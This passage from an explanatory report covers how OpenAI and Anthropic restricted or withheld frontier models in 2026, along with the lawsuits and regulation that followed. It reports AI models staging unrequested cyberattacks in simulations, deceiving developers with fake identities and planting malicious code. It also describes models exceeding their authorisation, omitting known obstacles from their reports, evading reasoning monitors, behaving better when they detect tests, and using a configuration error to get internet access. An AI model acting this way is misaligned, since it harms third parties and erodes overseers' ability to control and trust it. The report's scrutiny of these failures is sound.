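The developers' answer works for some dangers but not others. A person who wants help making a poison needs only one model that will help. If a capable model without safeguards is already available, a second company adds little harm by relaxing its own safeguards.

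Harm that a company's own agents cause without anyone asking is different, because each company's incidents add to the total. If two companies' agents each cause 10 serious incidents a year, and one company relaxes its controls so that its agents cause 20, the total rises from 20 to 30. The other company's carelessness doesn't offset the increase. OpenAI's summary of its clause refers to "a high-risk system" and doesn't separate the two kinds of danger, though the failures that most alarmed people in 2026, including the Hugging Face breach, were of the second kind.

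Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Altman has since said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. That is hard to reconcile with the clause OpenAI adopted in 2025. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers jointly promise not to exceed a certain level of capability until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them.

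Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI published a score of roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and scores below 0.8 for its latest models. According to TechCrunch, Pachocki admitted that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's scores because they come from its internal code.

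*People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, argued a week later for shared standards, under which a company that took more precautions would no longer be at a competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments might have. Until that is settled, a company that keeps to a shared limit has to trust its rivals to do the same.

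### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that build or defend widely used software. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix those flaws before attackers had similar tools.

The restriction was a clear change for a company that had been releasing its main models to the public at launch, but according to the model's system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required it. Anthropic had weakened its written pledge in February and then acted more cautiously than its rules required in April, so a change to a company's framework is a poor guide to what the company will do next.

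The restriction also delayed public access to this class of model by only two months, until Anthropic released Fable 5 with strong safeguards. Defenders got a head start of weeks, which is enough to fix many flaws in actively maintained software but not in old equipment that nobody updates.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI determined on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Help Net Security reports that the company then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. Many Astra training and testing jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

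The release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refused advanced cybersecurity requests, so access to those capabilities stayed restricted. For all other uses, the limited first stage was very short. A few days of use by a few organisations can reveal common failures, but not failures that are very rare or take longer to appear.

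By 2026, OpenAI's standard had risen, at least for publishing system cards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated the day of the model's release, whereas GPT-4o's card appeared 87 days after launch. It covers whether Astra obeys restrictions, deceives users and can evade monitors, and includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

On 28 September the UK institute reported that Astra had carried out unrequested attacks in simulations, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes how the model created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. The Next Web reported that Astra carried out one such kind of attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version with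 OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off, and Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. The institute's researchers were still concerned, because Astra also attacked targets that it had said were real.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users. Jackson adds that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones.

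Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding what she called laziness, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. For example, an agent repairing a program might lack permission to open one of the files. A lazy agent gives up even if there is another permitted way to do the job, while an overly persistent one finds somebody else's password and opens the file. Training that rewards only finished tasks encourages this excessive persistence. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

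These failings don't match any of the three capabilities that OpenAI tracked in its 2025 framework. The framework may still have influenced the decision, because an agent that ignores its limits and has Critical cybersecurity skills might fail the requirement for sufficient safeguards. But Jain publicly attributed the decision to the model's conduct, not to a capability threshold.

A day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would hold back its new model, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the advantage of the newer version. Beaumont (2026) called the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, and the company planned to build later versions from the same base model.

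Some people suspect that companies announce such dangers to make their products sound powerful. Jackson thinks this is at most part of the reason, because many people who work on AI believe the dangers are real, and investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make it. Google, Meta and xAI were behind and had strong reasons to press ahead despite safety concerns to catch up.

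Several academics made a similar argument in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such decisions. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

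### The version that OpenAI did release

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the findings in the model's system card, which allow a partial comparison of the three versions.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's decision | Released from 3 September | Withheld on 28 September | Released later |
| Cybersecurity level | Critical | Not given in the announcement | Critical |
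| Self-improvement level | Below High | Not given in the announcement | High |
| Conduct in OpenAI's alignment tests | Basis for comparison | Below the bar on scope and authorisation | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most |
| Honesty about its own work | Basis for comparison | Below the bar | More likely to omit known obstacles |

GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.2 Astra may have had a milder form of it, or OpenAI may have decided to accept more of it. Outsiders could find out only if OpenAI published the results of all three models on the same tests.

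GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading some monitoring of its written reasoning and showed more signs of recognising tests. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can score the same as an older model while behaving worse in real use. Suppose a model oversteps its limits in 2 percent of tasks it thinks are real and 0.2 percent of tasks it suspects are tests. If it recognises half the tests, testers measure a rate of 1.1 percent. If it recognises nine in ten, they measure 0.38 percent, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. thezvi concluded that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground.

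OpenAI did expand its monitoring for unauthorised actions, and it planned to give the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group. So it accepted a model that behaved no better on most tests, and it relied more heavily on the controls around that model. A framework that considers risk after safeguards permits this, but the safety of the release then depends on how well the monitoring works.

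### The reviews announced in November

OpenAI's statement of 18 November described changes to training as well as the safety reviews before each wider stage of use, which slow releases. OpenAI no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems so that staff can find security gaps.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September. It has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

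Being able to stop an experiment quickly helps only if staff decide to stop it. In June, OpenAI staff let an evaluation continue after receiving an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Anyone who wants an experiment to continue must now show that it is safe, the burden of proof that Brundage had accused OpenAI of reversing.

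Most of these changes affect what happens before release. The Indian Express noted that OpenAI's September guidelines for safety documentation cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The November reviews cover deployment, but OpenAI published no score or failure rate that would stop a release. The main evidence that OpenAI has raised its release threshold is therefore how it handled GPT-6.1 Astra.

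### What drove the restraint

Each decision to restrict a model followed tests. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its cybersecurity skills, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra for the same reason, and GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in tests of its conduct. This supports the companies' claim that they were responding to evidence, although they also chose the tests and decided which results would justify a restriction.

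The public incidents probably changed how OpenAI read such evidence, because an agent that exceeds its authority in a test looks more alarming after similar agents have broken into another company. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for its August pause, so it isn't clear how much each one mattered. Anthropic decided to hold back Mythos Preview three months before the breach, which shows that danger measured in tests could be reason enough to hold a model back.

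Security was a separate reason for OpenAI to delay training as well as releases. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company said in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

There is little evidence that the developers held back to save money. A restricted release does spare a developer from running a costly model for everyone, but OpenAI wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any safety incident.

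**Legal and political pressure.** OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra a day before technology executives met President Trump in Washington. California was investigating the Hugging Face breach, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). That month OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules and backed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. A company that expects regulation has reason to show that it can restrain itself and to support rules that would bind its competitors.

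California sued OpenAI on 16 November, two days before the company described its new reviews. The suit may have influenced when OpenAI published the statement, but most of the work it described had begun in the summer. The state alleges that the breach was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

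The public record can't show how much each of these pressures mattered. A better test of the restraint will come when a developer again has a model slightly below its release threshold, a rival has released a stronger one, and the incidents are no longer in the news.

### Laws that bind developers to their frameworks

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027.

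These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own rules, but they largely let the company decide what those rules are. In California, a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. A clause about rivals would be lawful as long as the company followed it.

A company can also have more than one set of rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the California law and Europe's code of practice. The document says OpenAI will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. It is less clear that the California law would bind OpenAI to a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

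Older laws may fill part of that gap. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta based his suit on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, so a company may face legal consequences for what it says about its safety practices even outside the framework the new law requires.

### Ordinary harms to consumers

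Anthropic and OpenAI restricted these models for reasons other than the harms that ordinary chatbot users had suffered. OpenAI's framework partly explains this, because it tracks only risks that are severe and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Emotional dependence develops slowly, and a bad medical answer usually harms one person at a time. The 2025 revision also moved persuasion from the framework to other company rules.

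OpenAI does test for some of these harms. The GPT-6 Astra system card has sections on users under 18, health questions, and simulated conversations about mental health. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the company promised that problems with a model's personality or reliability could block its launch, and in October 2026 it announced new protections for teenagers. These are improvements, but protections added to a product already released don't show that OpenAI would withhold a new model for failing such a test.

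At least eight states were already suing OpenAI when California sued, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI kept ChatGPT online throughout and responded that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving the model.
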